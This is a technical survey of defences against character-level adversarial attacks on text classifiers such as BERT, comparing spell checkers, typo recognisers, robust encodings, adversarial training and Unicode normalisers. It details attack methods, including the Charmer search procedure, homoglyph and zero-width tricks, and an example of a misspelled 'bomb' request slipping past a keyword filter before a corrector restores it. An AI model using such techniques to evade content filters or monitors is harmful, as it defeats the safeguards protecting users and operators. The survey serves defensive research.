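Few other studies tested both kinds of defence against the same attack. *TextBugger* (2018), for example, tested a spell checker against an attacker who could only query the model, and adversarial training against one who could read its weights, so its results do not show which defence is better.

Noise training can match a spell checker when the attacker doesn't search for the most damaging typo. Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, swapped two inner letters at random in the words of hateful posts and tested seven hate-speech classifiers, all older than BERT. They either doubled the training set by adding misspelled copies or ran a simple spell checker on the test posts. They measured F1, which is high when a classifier catches most hateful posts and raises few false alarms. Noise training did better for four classifiers, and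 the spell checker did better for the other three by only 0.01 each. The largest difference was for a neural network trained on the smallest dataset, which scored 0.61 with noise training and 0.43 with the spell checker. These conditions favour noise training because the same program made the typos for training and testing.

*Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) used an attack between these extremes. The attack made 50 altered versions of each review and picked one that changed BERT's answer. If none did, it picked the version that lowered BERT's confidence the most. The edits could change outer letters, such as turning "best" into "bets". One of the training methods added a set of adversarial examples to the data, and the other drew new ones on every pass. The paper's own front end, DISP, uses one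 BERT model to flag suspicious words and another to estimate a replacement from the context.

| Defence | SST-2: insert | SST-2: delete | SST-2: swap | IMDb: insert | IMDb: delete | IMDb: swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0 | 65.4 | 67.7 | 85.9 | 86.0 | 85.7 |
| Added adversarial examples | 80.7 | 80.7 | 82.1 | 87.7 | 87.7 | 87.5 |
| New examples on every pass | 81.9 | 81.8 | 80.3 | 89.6 | 88.2 | 87.9 |
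| Spell checker | 90.8 | 81.9 | 88.4 | 88.3 | 87.9 | 88.3 |
| DISP | 82.8 | 82.8 | 83.0 | 93.1 | 93.0 | 93.0 |

On the short SST-2 reviews, the spell checker clearly beat both training methods against insertions and swaps, and matched the better one against deletions. On the much longer IMDb reviews, it had no clear advantage. It caught most of the typos, but about 96% of the words it changed were ones the attacker hadn't altered. DISP, which was better at telling altered words from unaltered ones in those reviews, still did better than training.

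Models trained on noise reached around 80% accuracy on short reviews here, compared with 47% in the study by Pruthi and colleagues. The weaker attack probably explains much of the difference. It tried only fifty random versions, which left most possible typos untested, and Zhou and colleagues do not say whether they repeated the search against each defended model.

Khan, Shahid and Singh (2022) got a split result when they compared the two defences on German posts in *White-Box Attacks on Hate-speech BERT Classifiers in German*. Their attack used the model's attention scores to find important words, then altered them with the kinds of edit that Pruthi and colleagues had used, such as changing "musste" to "muszte". Their front end replaced each word with the most similarly spelled word in the training set if the match was close enough. For the other defence, they trained the model on a mixture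 of normal and attacked posts.

| Defence | Attack success on HASOC 2019, % | Attack success on GermEval 2021, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1 | 93.5 |
| Front end | 9.5 | 5.3 |
| Trained to abstain | 1 | 11.1 |

Each defence did better on one dataset, but they performed different tasks. The trained model learned to label attacked posts "ABSTAIN", whereas the front end lets the classifier decide whether they are hateful. A moderator would still have to read every post the trained model flagged. Khan and colleagues also do not say whether they searched for new typos after adding each defence. Their results show that BERT can learn to spot inner-letter typos, but not which defence classifies misspelled posts better.

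Two more studies used DeepWordBug, an attack that makes far more than one or two typos. Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured an average of about 12 character edits when it attacked BERT on news items. In Gupta and colleagues' movie-review experiment, their rewriting front end lowered the attack's success rate, while adversarial training raised it from 81.4% to 89.9%. That increase is weak evidence about training on typos, because the training method came from work on attacks that replace whole words. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also found that adversarial training against word replacements made a model slightly easier to fool with character edits.

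*SHIELD* (2020) reports the opposite ranking under DeepWordBug. With BERT, adversarial training reached 25% accuracy on movie reviews, 47% on hate speech and 73% on clickbait. The recogniser of Pruthi and colleagues reached 11%, 33% and 51%, and on movie reviews it did worse than no defence, which reached 20%. The adversarial training followed Miyato and colleagues, whose method shifts embeddings and uses no misspellings, so its lead can't come from training on similar typos. *SHIELD* does not specify the recogniser's backoff, and its description of the attack does not mention any restriction on changing first and last letters. The recogniser relies heavily on those two letters, and its large lead in the earlier study came against an attacker who could not change them.

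## Which defence holds up when the attacker adapts?

The recogniser and the robust encodings did well against attackers who could change only the inner letters of a word. In 2024, Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested both with Charmer, an attack that searches for edits that fool the whole defended system and can run with or without the inner-letter constraints. On movie reviews, the unconstrained version fooled both systems on every sentence they had classified correctly. Adversarial training gave real protection in the same paper, but it was tested against an attacker with a much smaller budget.

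### How Charmer searches

Charmer treats every edit as a change to one slot. It adds an empty slot at each end of the text and between neighbouring characters, so "Hello" becomes "·H·e·l·l·o·". A text of $L$ characters then has $2L+1$ slots. Filling an empty slot inserts a character, overwriting a filled slot replaces its character, and emptying a filled slot deletes its character.

To compare edits, the attack uses the gap between the best score of any wrong class and the score of the correct class $y$:

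$$\mathcal L(f(S),y)=\max_{c\neq y} f(S)_c-f(S)_y .$$

The gap is negative while the classifier is right, and the attack has succeeded once it is positive. The search repeats four steps:

1. Put a test character, the space, into each slot in turn and record the gap. If the slot already holds a space, delete it instead.
2. Keep the $n$ slots with the largest gaps. The standard setting is $n=20$.
3. Try every character of the alphabet in each of these slots, as well as a deletion, and keep the version with the largest gap.
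4. Stop if the classifier now gives the wrong answer. Otherwise return to step 1 with the edited text, until the edits run out.

The limit was ten edits for most datasets and twenty for AG-News, whose texts are longer. The alphabet consisted of the characters that occur in the dataset, of which the SST-2 movie reviews have 55.

An average SST-2 sentence has about 214 slots, so one round takes roughly 214 + 20 × 56 = 1,334 runs of the classifier. Trying every character in every slot would take about 12,000. The shortcut seems to miss very few successful attacks when the attacker has only one edit. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* compared Charmer with an exhaustive search on small character-level classifiers, in twelve combinations of dataset and training setting. Accuracy under Charmer was never more than 0.2 percentage points above accuracy under the exhaustive search.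 With several edits, Charmer can miss more attacks, because it keeps only one version of the sentence after each round.

Charmer uses the classifier's scores and needs no gradients, so a front end that blocks gradients does not stop it. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also built a gradient-based version, which did worse than the standard one. Against undefended BERT on SST-2, the gradient-based version succeeded on 97.5% of sentences with an average of 2.7 edits, while the standard version succeeded on 100% with 1.5 edits. The older attack DeepWordBug, which picks out important words and makes random typos in them, succeeded on 81.4% with 3.7 edits.

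### Testing the two front ends

For the first defence, the researchers trained Pruthi and colleagues' strongest recogniser and placed it in front of a BERT sentiment classifier. For the second, they trained BERT on Jones and colleagues' agglomerative clusters. Charmer could make up to ten edits per sentence and received the scores of the complete system, including the front end. The researchers first applied all five inner-letter constraints, then dropped them one at a time, and finally dropped them all.

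| Constraints on the attacker | Attack success against the recogniser, % | Attack success against the encodings, % |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 70.34 | 0.96 |
| All except the ban on short words | 74.61 | 0.96 |
| All except one edit per word | 74.09 | 5.46 |
| All except the fixed last letter | 93.91 | 71.72 |
| All except the fixed first letter | 98.58 | 88.93 |
| All except lowercase English letters only | 99.22 | 98.09 |
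| None | 100.00 | 100.00 |

With all five constraints in place, the encodings withstood almost every attack. Charmer changed 7 of 732 correct answers, a success rate of 0.96%, which left accuracy at 83%. This is close to the exact robust accuracy of 80.7% that Jones and colleagues computed.

The recogniser did much worse than in the earlier studies, even though the attacker still obeyed the constraints. Accuracy under attack works out at 26%, compared with 68% after two edits in Pruthi and colleagues' study and 53% with a typo allowed in every word in Jones and colleagues' study. Charmer could make more edits than Pruthi and colleagues' attack and searched more thoroughly than Jones and colleagues' attack. It could also replace a letter with any other letter, while Pruthi and colleagues allowed only neighbouring keys. The classifiers and recognisers differed between the three studies, so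 the attack may not account for the whole difference. The recogniser still helped, since undefended BERT scored only 3% under the same constrained attack.

Two of the constraints on the attacker matter little. Letting the attacker edit short words makes no difference to the encodings, because Jones and colleagues built the clusters for an attacker who could do so. Allowing several edits in one word has a small effect on both defences. For the encodings, dropping any one of the other three constraints raises the attacker's success rate from about 1% to over 70%. The rate rises most when the attacker can use characters other than lowercase English letters, such as punctuation marks, accented letters and spaces.

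When the attacker had no constraints, the recogniser made BERT easier to fool. Charmer needed an average of 1.28 edits with the recogniser and 1.47 without it. In one review, replacing the first "a" in "charming" with a space was enough, because the recogniser changed "ch rming" to "cold running".

### The same test on sentence pairs

Abad Rocamora and colleagues repeated the experiment on three tasks in which the model compares two texts. Charmer could edit only one of the two.

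| Constraints on the attacker | Recogniser: RTE | Recogniser: MNLI | Recogniser: QNLI | Encodings: RTE | Encodings: MNLI | Encodings: QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 42.2 | 87.4 | 43.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Last letter free | 63.9 | 96.2 | 57.6 | 44.4 | 75.3 | 55.0 |
| First letter free | 69.9 | 97.1 | 57.1 | 47.4 | 82.9 | 67.3 |
| Other characters allowed | 70.5 | 97.9 | 65.5 | 57.0 | 96.6 | 94.6 |
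| None | 92.2 | 100.0 | 86.4 | 65.9 | 100.0 | 98.6 |

The pattern is similar, with two exceptions, both on QNLI. The encodings are far better than the recogniser under the full constraints but clearly worse once the attacker can use other characters. With no constraints on the attacker, the recogniser still classifies about 10% of all examples correctly, compared with 1% for the encodings.

The other exception is RTE, where the unconstrained attack succeeded on only 65.9% of the examples that the encoding-based model had answered correctly. But that model was right on fewer than half of the unaltered examples, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

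These success rates are lower limits, because Charmer does not find every attack. On QNLI, letting it edit the same word twice slightly reduced its success against the recogniser, from 43.05% to 42.51%. Every attack possible under the stricter rule was still possible, so the search must have missed a few that it had found before.

### Training BERT on Charmer's edits

The paper's third defence was adversarial training. The researchers trained BERT with TRADES, which penalises a model for answering differently on clean and altered text, and used Charmer to find the most harmful single edit for each example. They trained five models from different random starting points, each for one pass through SST-2. For comparison, they trained models with TextGrad, an attack that uses gradients to replace whole tokens.

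They then attacked the models with one Charmer edit, and separately with TextFooler, which replaces words with near-synonyms. The third column below is calculated from the success rates and each model's clean accuracy.

| Training | Success of one Charmer edit, % | Accuracy after one Charmer edit, % | Success of TextFooler, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.02 | 33 | 95.16 |
| On Charmer edits | 20.34 | 69 | 95.17 |
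| On TextGrad replacements | 67.34 | 26 | 71.36 |

Training on Charmer's edits cut the attack's success by about two thirds and more than doubled accuracy under attack. This gain is much larger than the 1.2 points Pruthi and colleagues got from adversarial training, so their weak result was probably due to their training procedure.

The protection did not extend to other kinds of attack. Training on character edits left the model as vulnerable to TextFooler as before, and training on token replacements gave no protection against character edits. The rise from 64.02% to 67.34% in the table is too small to show that token training does harm, since the results varied by almost five points between runs. The accuracy curves during training do suggest harm, though. Clean accuracy and accuracy under character edits both kept rising with Charmer, but with TextGrad they rose for about 400 steps and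 then began to fall.

### One edit against ten

Abad Rocamora and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is more promising than typo correctors for character-level robustness. But they tested the trained model against attacks with one edit and the typo correctors against attacks with up to ten. That difference is large enough to change the result, since the Charmer attack succeeds against ordinary BERT 64% of the time with one edit and 100% with ten. Neither the main experiments nor the appendix tests the trained model against more than one edit.

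The reported averages allow one fair comparison, which is how often a single edit succeeds. Without constraints, Charmer fooled the recogniser on every sentence, with a mean of 1.28 edits. Since each success took at least one edit, no more than 28% of the sentences can have needed two or more. A single edit was therefore enough for at least 72%, compared with 20% for the trained model. With the recogniser, at most 25% of all test sentences stay correct under one unconstrained edit.

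| System | Edits allowed | Inner-letter constraints | Accuracy under attack, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no defence | 1 | No | 33 |
| BERT trained on Charmer edits | 1 | No | 69 |
| BERT with recogniser | 1 | No | At most 25 |
| BERT, no defence | 10 | No | 0 |
| BERT with recogniser | 10 | No | 0 |
| BERT with encodings | 10 | No | 0 |
| BERT with recogniser | 10 | Yes | 26 |
| BERT with encodings | 10 | Yes | 83 |

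The conclusion therefore holds for the recogniser against one unconstrained edit, where the trained model leads by at least 44 points and the recogniser is worse than no defence. The calculation does not cover the encodings. If the attacker must obey the inner-letter constraints, the encodings are the better choice on this evidence, since they keep 83% accuracy against ten edits, while the trained model keeps 69% against one unconstrained edit. The trained model would probably do better against a constrained attacker, but its accuracy on unaltered text is only 87%, so it could not beat the encodings by much.

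The test also matched the trained model's preparation more closely than the front ends'. The model had trained on Charmer's edits and faced the same kind of edit in the test. Pruthi and colleagues and Jones and colleagues had designed their front ends for inner-letter typos, but the test included edits that those designs did not cover. The experiment shows that these two front ends fail on edits they weren't designed for, but not how a front end built for the wider set of edits would compare with a model trained on them.

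### What happens with more edits

Later work on LEAF, the faster method for training CLIP's text encoder, gives some idea of how well a model trained on one edit withstands several. Abad Rocamora and colleagues attacked each encoder with Charmer, without allowing the attack to create new English words, and measured how far the embedding of a picture caption moved. A score of 100 means the embedding did not change direction.

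| Edits | Original encoder | LEAF encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9 | 86.6 |
| 2 | 33.2 | 73.2 |
| 3 | 20.4 | 60.0 |
| 4 | 12.8 | 49.4 |

The LEAF encoder was trained with only single edits, yet three edits moved its embeddings less than one edit moved those of the original CLIP encoder. LEAF also made image search more robust. With the original ViT-L/14 model, two edits to the query reduced the share of searches that ranked the right picture first from 49.1% to 30.7%. With LEAF, the share fell from 48.7% to 40.2%. LEAF also classified AG-News items by topic more accurately than the original CLIP at every budget from one edit to five, and the original's accuracy was close to zero from four edits on.

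Training therefore helps a model resist more edits than it has seen. But the protection weakens with each further edit, and on some tasks a single edit roughly halves the score. On Yelp reviews, the CLIP ViT-L/14 model with robust text and image encoders scored 82.0% on clean text and 43.8% after one edit. On IMDb film reviews, it fell from 61.4% to 31.0%. CLIP was not trained on these tasks, so a BERT classifier trained on them could be more robust.

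The certified classifiers in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* give a second indication of how accuracy falls as the attacker makes more edits. One of them scored 70.0% on SST-2, 48.8% after one Charmer edit and 30.7% after two, so the second edit lowered accuracy almost as much as the first. If the Charmer-trained BERT lost accuracy at anything like that rate, it would have little left after ten edits, though a pre-trained model like BERT might decline more slowly. Attacking the existing trained model with two, five and ten edits would show how fast its accuracy falls.

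### Are the relaxed edits realistic?

Charmer's most frequent edits are fairly mild, which weakens the objection that an attacker who ignores the constraints produces text nobody would accept. Across the datasets in the 2024 paper, its most frequent edits to undefended BERT's input were mostly insertions of punctuation and symbols such as brackets, commas, question marks and dollar signs. "It's a %harming and often affecting journey" was enough to change a review's classification from positive to negative, and a reader would still understand it. TextBugger, an attack from 2018, already inserted spaces into words.

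The unconstrained attacks also needed fewer edits, which kept the altered sentences closer to the originals. Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured this similarity with a sentence encoder that gives 1 for identical meaning. Against the recogniser, the average similarity was 0.90 without the constraints and 0.85 with them, though human readers might judge it differently.

Some relaxed edits are invisible to readers, such as adding zero-width spaces, which take up no room on the screen. In *Antares-Smaug* (2026), a study of attacks on language models, placing one after every character reduced a fine-tuned model's correct answers by 72%. Spammers have no reason to avoid such characters, so the rule about lowercase English letters is the hardest of the five to justify.

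The case is weaker for edits that turn one word into another. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues let Charmer make any two edits to picture captions, it changed "stop sign" to "shop sign" and "bananas" to "bandanas". An image generator that draws a shop sign has followed the edited caption. Some of the classification results have the same problem. In one MNLI example, Charmer changed "are not able to be searched" to "are Got able to be searched", which removes the negation, so it is understandable if a model's answer changes. Allowing edits to first letters makes such changes more likely, so a success rate of 100% overstates the number of real errors, and only human readers could establish by how much.

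The attacker also needs extensive access to the model, because Charmer has to submit more than a thousand versions of an average review for each edit and receive exact scores for all of them. Altered texts found by searching against one undefended model do not transfer well to another. The best success rate was 55%, from BERT to its relative RoBERTa on MNLI, and no combination exceeded 10% on AG-News. A service that returns only a label, or limits the number of queries, would be harder to attack this way. These restrictions would protect both trained models and front ends, but not if the attacker can run a copy of the system.

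### Could a front end be rebuilt for these edits?

A front end can, in principle, handle changes beyond a word's inner letters. Designers can train a recogniser on misspellings with altered outer letters, stray symbols and misplaced spaces. For robust encodings, they choose the set of permitted typos.

Encodings are harder to use against a larger set of typos, because more words get linked together. If the attacker can change first letters, "cat", "bat", "hat" and "rat" are all one edit apart, and connected components would put them in a single cluster. Agglomerative clustering could keep them separate, but the attacker could then move a word from one cluster to another. A fixed rule could remove stray symbols from the middle of a word before encoding, but added spaces are harder to handle because the encoding treats the two halves of a split word as two words.

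Designers can also use adversarial training to rebuild a corrector. *Learning from Mistakes* (2024) does this for Chinese text with a system called LIMIT, which generates a corrected sentence and learns from its own errors as well as from ordinary misspellings. The paper argues that real spelling errors and attacks both change as models and tasks change, so a corrector trained on a fixed set of errors falls behind. Such a system partly removes the choice between a front end and adversarial training, because the designer trains the front end on attacks and can leave the main model unchanged.

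A rebuilt front end needs a new adaptive test, and a weak attack can make it look safe. *MaskPure* (2024) purifies the input with random masking and reports better results than recent defences based on adversarial training. The only character-level attack it tested was DeepWordBug. On AG-News, DeepWordBug fooled undefended BERT on 60.5% of texts, while the Charmer attack fooled it on 98.5% with about a third as many edits. A defence that stops most DeepWordBug attacks can therefore still be vulnerable to an attack with a better search method.

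A certificate avoids this problem because it does not depend on any particular attack. *CERT-ED* (2024) extends such guarantees to edit distance and can count edits by character or by word. For a classifier that has to withstand a few arbitrary character changes, such a certificate is stronger evidence than any of the attack results above, as long as it covers enough edits for the task.

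## What new weaknesses does a front end add?

A front end changes the text before the main model reads it, so any mistake it makes becomes part of the model's input. An attacker can look for inputs that cause such mistakes. Noise training avoids some of these weaknesses but has others.

### Correcting to the wrong word

The string "stupd" is one edit away from both "stupid" and "stud". If a checker picks "stud", then "people should stop being stupd" becomes a sentence with no insult or visible misspelling for the main model to detect. *Context-Sensitive Malicious Spelling Error Correction* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2019) uses this typo to show why deliberate misspellings are hard to repair.

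They put random typos into the most toxic word of online comments and into words typical of spam, with at most two edits per word. Then they ran three ready-made checkers, two of which sometimes chose the wrong word:

| Typed | Intended | Checker's choice | Change the checker made |
|---|---|---|---|
| ahte | hate | ate (Ekphrasis) | removed the h |
| grfat | great | graft (PyEnchant) | swapped f and a |
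| tobs | jobs | bots (PyEnchant) | exchanged t and b |

"Ate" and "graft" are as close to the typed strings as the intended words are, if a swap counts as one edit. The three checkers restored 32% to 71% of the altered words in comments and 53% to 64% in spam. The rest include typos that a checker left unchanged and typos it turned into wrong words.

Gong and colleagues built a corrector that uses context to choose among the nearest dictionary words. It represents each word by an embedding and measures how well a combination of the neighbouring words' embeddings $v_i$ can reproduce the embedding $v_c$ of a candidate $c$:

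$$\mathrm{dist}(c)=\sum_{p=1}^{4}\frac1p\,\min_{a}\frac{1}{\lVert v_c\rVert}\Big\lVert\sum_{0<|i|\le p}a_i v_i-v_c\Big\rVert^2 .$$

The corrector picks the candidate with the smallest distance. The weight $1/p$ gives closer neighbours more influence, so in "the stu\*pid and stubborn administrators" the word "stubborn" counts for more than "administrators". The corrector restored 84% of the altered words in comments and 79% in spam. But the attacker also writes the context, and can make it short or misleading.

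Typos that remove more letters are harder to repair. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (2018), which introduced DeepWordBug, tested a simple autocorrector in front of a word-level classifier with four possible answers. The classifier was 88.45% accurate on clean text.

| Edits to each attacked word | Accuracy without corrector, % | Accuracy with corrector, % |
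|---|---|---|
| One insertion | 12.28 | 82.07 |
| One swap | 14.77 | 77.34 |
| One replacement | 12.28 | 74.85 |
| One deletion | 14.06 | 62.43 |
| Two replacements | 11.90 | 54.54 |
| Two deletions | 14.25 | 33.67 |

The corrector helped in every case, but with two deletions per word, accuracy was still not far above random guessing. The attacker chose these words without the corrector in place, so one who adapted to the corrector could probably lower accuracy further.

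The spell checker After the Deadline slightly lowered a word-level classifier's accuracy under attack, and it lowered accuracy more for a classifier that reads both words and characters. In tests by Pruthi and colleagues, the spell checker reduced the second classifier's accuracy from 56.6% to 48.5% when an attacker chose one edit.

A noise-trained model avoids this failure because it never has to choose between "stud" and "stupid". It can still misread "stupd", but it receives the letters as typed and can use the rest of the sentence to interpret them. If the attacker types "stud" itself, both defences can rely only on context.

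### Erasing the decisive word

If an attacker changes "the plot is insipid" to "the plot is insippid" and a recogniser with the neutral backoff cannot identify the word, the classifier receives "the plot is a". Any unrecognisable spelling will remove the criticism, so the attacker does not need a typo that leads to a particular wrong word. The pass-through backoff would keep the misspelled word, but it leaves the attacker more spellings to try.

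Robust encodings can erase words too, because Jones and colleagues replace unknown strings with BERT's placeholder for a hidden word. An attacker allowed several edits per word can often produce such a string. BERT learned to guess hidden words from context, but "gripping" fits after "the plot is" as well as "insipid" does.

Correction can also remove evidence of an attack. Gong and colleagues give the example of a scam email that reads "Please pya any fees you may owe to our company". Once a corrector changes "pya" to "pay", the message looks like an ordinary request for payment. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* also objects that, after correction, the classifier can no longer distinguish the deliberate misspelling from a normal message.

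A noise-trained model receives "pya" uncorrected and could learn that such misspellings are common in spam. However, ordinary noise augmentation adds the same random typos to spam and legitimate messages, so the model learns that typos don't help distinguish the two.

### Splitting and joining words

Recognisers and robust encodings both treat any text between two spaces as a word. An attacker can therefore change "a worthless film" to "a worth less film". Both "worth" and "less" are correctly spelled, so a checker that looks for unknown words finds nothing to correct.

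Removing a space causes a different problem for a recogniser that outputs one word for each string. If "not good" becomes "notgood", even its best guess loses either "not" or "good". Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out that earlier tests of these defences ruled out edits to spaces, although real attacks use them. Their attack, Charmer, could edit spaces when it defeated both front ends on every movie review.

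Some front ends process more than one word at a time. BERT-Defense considers several ways of dividing the text, and a model that rewrites whole sentences can also join or separate words. But these front ends can add spacing errors, for example by changing "worth less than the ticket" to "worthless than the ticket".

Noise training handles spaces more easily. The noise program only needs to insert and delete spaces as it does other characters. The model then has to learn when "worth less" means "worthless", but it does not depend on a rule about where words begin and end.

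### Losing rare words, names and slang

A front end can corrupt input that is spelled correctly. If a robust encoding gives "abet" the same code as "at", the sentence "they abet thieves" may reach BERT as "they at thieves". A writer could hide a word this way by searching the clusters for rare words that share codes with harmless ones. The robust accuracy that Jones and colleagues report does not cover this attack, only misspellings of a given sentence.

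A recogniser can introduce errors into clean text by replacing correctly spelled names. In Pruthi and colleagues' paraphrase test of 200 sentence pairs, such replacements lowered accuracy on unaltered text from 89.0% to 84.0%, a loss of ten correct answers, when the recogniser used the neutral backoff, which erases unknown words. Pass-through left clean accuracy unchanged. Under the stronger attack, which made two edits, accuracy was 82.5% with the neutral backoff and 81.5% with pass-through, a difference of two answers.

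Correctors also overwrite spellings that people use on purpose. Gong and colleagues ran their corrector on 571 tweets with real misspellings, then passed the output to a hate-speech classifier. To protect slang, they had added frequent words from the training tweets, such as "lol" and "tmr", to the corrector's dictionary. It still changed "kys", an abbreviation for "kill yourself", to "keys", and the classifier then mislabelled the tweet. It also changed "nsw", probably New South Wales, to "new".

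A corrector can improve the detection of one kind of abuse while hindering the detection of another. With correction, the classifier's F1 score rose from 0.623 to 0.660 for racist tweets but fell slightly, from 0.701 to 0.692, for sexist ones, which often contained abbreviations.

A noise-trained model receives "abet", "kys" and unusual names as written, so it avoids most of these losses. It can still blur the distinction between two real words if its training typos turn one into the other, as the LEAF experiments with "bear" and "beer" showed.

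### When two components read different text

Many systems have a filter that checks whether a message is acceptable and a main model that acts on it. If only one of them reads the corrected text, the filter may approve a message that differs from the one the model receives.

In *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026) attacked models that control a robot from camera images and a written command. Every altered command had to stay close to the original, remain readable as the same instruction and contain no word for the attacker's real goal. "Put the bowl on the staove" meets these conditions, since a person or a spell checker would read "staove" as "stove". In the paper's example, a change this small makes the robot put the bowl on the plate instead. A filter that corrected the spelling before checking the command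 would therefore approve a harmless instruction, while the robot, reading the misspelled version, did something else.

Giving the robot the corrected text removes much of this gap. In simulated tasks, spell correction lowered the attack's success rate from 95.1% to 31.8%, and the robot kept 96.9% of its success on unaltered commands. Replacing each command with the nearest one on a list of approved tasks lowered the attack's success rate further, to 7.4%, and the robot kept 94.2% of its success on unaltered commands. This stricter method suits a robot with a fixed set of jobs, but it would turn a command for an unlisted job into a command for a different one.

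A corrector can also restore a forbidden word after a filter has missed it. Suppose a filter looks for the word "bomb" in the original text, and a corrector then fixes the spelling before the text reaches a chatbot. The filter finds nothing in "how to build a bmob", but the corrector changes "bmob" to "bomb" and the chatbot receives a clear request. The filter has to check the same corrected text that the chatbot receives to prevent this, and it may also need the original to detect signs of evasion.

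A front end can also create a mismatch between the text a model is trained on and the text it receives in use. In *DeBERTa-ConPara*, Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) trained eight versions of a detector for AI-generated text, with and without Unicode normalisation at each stage. They measured the share of AI-written texts that each version caught while wrongly flagging 1% of human-written ones. The two versions trained on normalised text but tested on raw text lost 12.79 and 15.80 percentage points when the test included attacks. The other six lost at most 3.39.

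Mady and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on agreement between the training text and the text the model receives in use. Yet the most robust versions were trained on raw text and received normalised text in use. This mismatch did no harm, probably because the raw training set contained plenty of clean text similar to the normalised text. A mismatch is dangerous when the main model has been trained only on a front end's output and then receives text that has bypassed the front end.

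Noise training alone does not create a second version of the text, so it does not create this gap. But if a separate filter has not had the same training, the filter and the main model can still interpret the same misspelling differently.

### Attacking the corrector itself

A neural corrector, like a classifier, has weak points that an attacker can search for. Charmer searched for the recogniser's weak points by attacking the complete system. Research on grammar correctors, which also repair spelling, shows that other designs have this problem too.

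In *Beyond Hard Samples*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2023) attacked correctors by replacing the words a corrector was least confident about with mistakes from real learners' writing, synonyms or antonyms. They also used a model that generates new errors. Under attack, the F0.5 score of a corrector built on the language model BART fell from 62.6 to 36.8 on a standard test. Some of that drop may reflect the extra errors in the text. The experiment had no classifier behind the corrector, so it does not show how many wrong final answers would follow.

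An attacker may not need access to the corrector. Raina and Gales (2022), in *Gender Bias and Universal Substitution Adversarial Attacks on Grammatical Error Correction Systems*, considered language exams that measure fluency by counting a corrector's changes. Because a candidate cannot query the corrector during the exam, Raina and Gales searched in advance for fixed word substitutions that make it change less. One replaced "life" with "metamorphosis".

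On two sets of essays not used in the search, the average number of corrections fell from 2.665 to 2.512 and from 2.554 to 2.437, counting only sentences that contained a substitution. These reductions of about 5% are small, and the substitutions change the meaning. The experiment is better evidence that an attack on a corrector can carry over to new text than that this attack is a serious threat.

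Without a corrector, an attacker has one fewer model to search for weaknesses. The attacker can still search the main model, and training that model on noise only makes successful attacks harder to find.

### What training lacks

A front end leaves a readable record of its corrections. If an insult passes a filter because a checker changed "stupd" to "stud", a moderator can compare the original and corrected texts, find the cause and add a rule. A noise-trained model produces only its answer, which does not show how it interpreted the misspelling.

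Repairs also take more work with adversarial training, because an operator has to repeat it for each task, as Jones and colleagues object, but can update a shared recogniser once for all tasks.

According to *TextBugger*, adversarial training also requires details of the attack and enough examples of it, but attackers can keep their methods private and change the settings often. Tang and colleagues make the same objection to adversarial training for correctors, which needs a large set of examples for each type of attack. They instead retrained correctors on sentences the correctors repeatedly got wrong, which improved resistance to all four of their attacks without examples built for any of them. A neural front end therefore still needs retraining when attacks change, but the retraining can be confined to that one component.

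## Which works against look-alike and invisible characters?

In recent tests, fixed rules that replace or delete look-alike and invisible characters protected models better than training on noisy text did, provided that the rules covered the characters the attacker used. Such rules can often recover the original text exactly, whereas a spelling corrector has to guess the intended word.

### The characters and the damage they do

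Computers store text as a sequence of numbers called code points, which the Unicode standard assigns to the characters of the world's scripts. Attackers exploit three kinds of character in particular:

- **Homoglyphs** look the same as another character, or nearly so, but have a different code point. The Latin letter a is U+0061, and the Cyrillic letter а is U+0430.
- **Zero-width characters** are invisible, but some scripts need them to control how neighbouring letters join.
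- **Full-width letters** are wide versions of Latin letters, such as "ｐａｙ", that line up with Chinese and Japanese characters.

*Antares-Smaug* measured the damage on Laya, an open model that reads a text and chooses from a list of labelled options. The researchers' fine-tuned version chose the correct option for 87.1% of 566 synthetic texts. The table shows how many of those correct answers became wrong after each edit. Variation selectors are invisible characters that set which version of a symbol appears, and a right-to-left override reverses the direction of displayed text.

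| Edit | Correct answers lost, % |
|---|---|
| Zero-width space after every character | 72 |
| Full-width letters | 71 |
| Cyrillic look-alike for every letter that has one | 57 |
| Variation selectors after 30% of characters | 54 |
| Combining accents | 12.4 |
| Greek look-alikes for 30% of letters | 11.8 |
| Cyrillic look-alikes for 10% of letters | 5.7 |
| Right-to-left override | 2.6 |

The more extra tokens an edit created, the more correct answers the model lost. Across 16 character edits, the rank correlation between the two was 0.96, where 1 means identical rankings.

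### The steps of a normaliser

A normaliser applies fixed rules to characters before the tokenizer runs. It usually applies compatibility normalisation, replaces look-alikes using a table, and removes format characters.

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines two ways in which characters can be equivalent. Canonically equivalent characters are different encodings of the same thing, such as Ç stored as one code point or as a C followed by a combining cedilla. Compatibility equivalence is looser and covers variants that may look different, such as full-width letters, superscripts and the joined letters "ﬁ". The standard offers four normal forms:

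| Form | Merges compatibility variants | Letters and accents |
|---|---|---|
| NFD | No | Separate |
| NFC | No | Combined where possible |
| NFKD | Yes | Separate |
| NFKC | Yes | Combined where possible |

NFKC turns full-width "ｐａｙ" into "pay", but it does not turn a Cyrillic а into a Latin a, because Unicode treats them as different letters. *Stringalign* (2026) points out that normalisation cannot give such look-alikes the same code point, so a normaliser needs a separate table for them. The Unicode Consortium publishes one with about 6,565 entries.

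The remaining step deletes the characters that Unicode classes as format characters, including zero-width spaces, soft hyphens and marks that control text direction. Suppose an attacker writes "pay" with a full-width p, a Cyrillic а and a zero-width space before the y:

| Stage | Characters |
|---|---|
| Attacked text | full-width p, Cyrillic а, zero-width space, y |
| After NFKC | p, Cyrillic а, zero-width space, y |
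| After the look-alike table | p, a, zero-width space, y |
| After removing format characters | p, a, y |

Real systems add further rules. Mady and colleagues' normaliser applies the look-alike table first. It then converts curly quotation marks and dashes to plain ones, applies NFKD, drops accents, deletes format characters and collapses repeated spaces.

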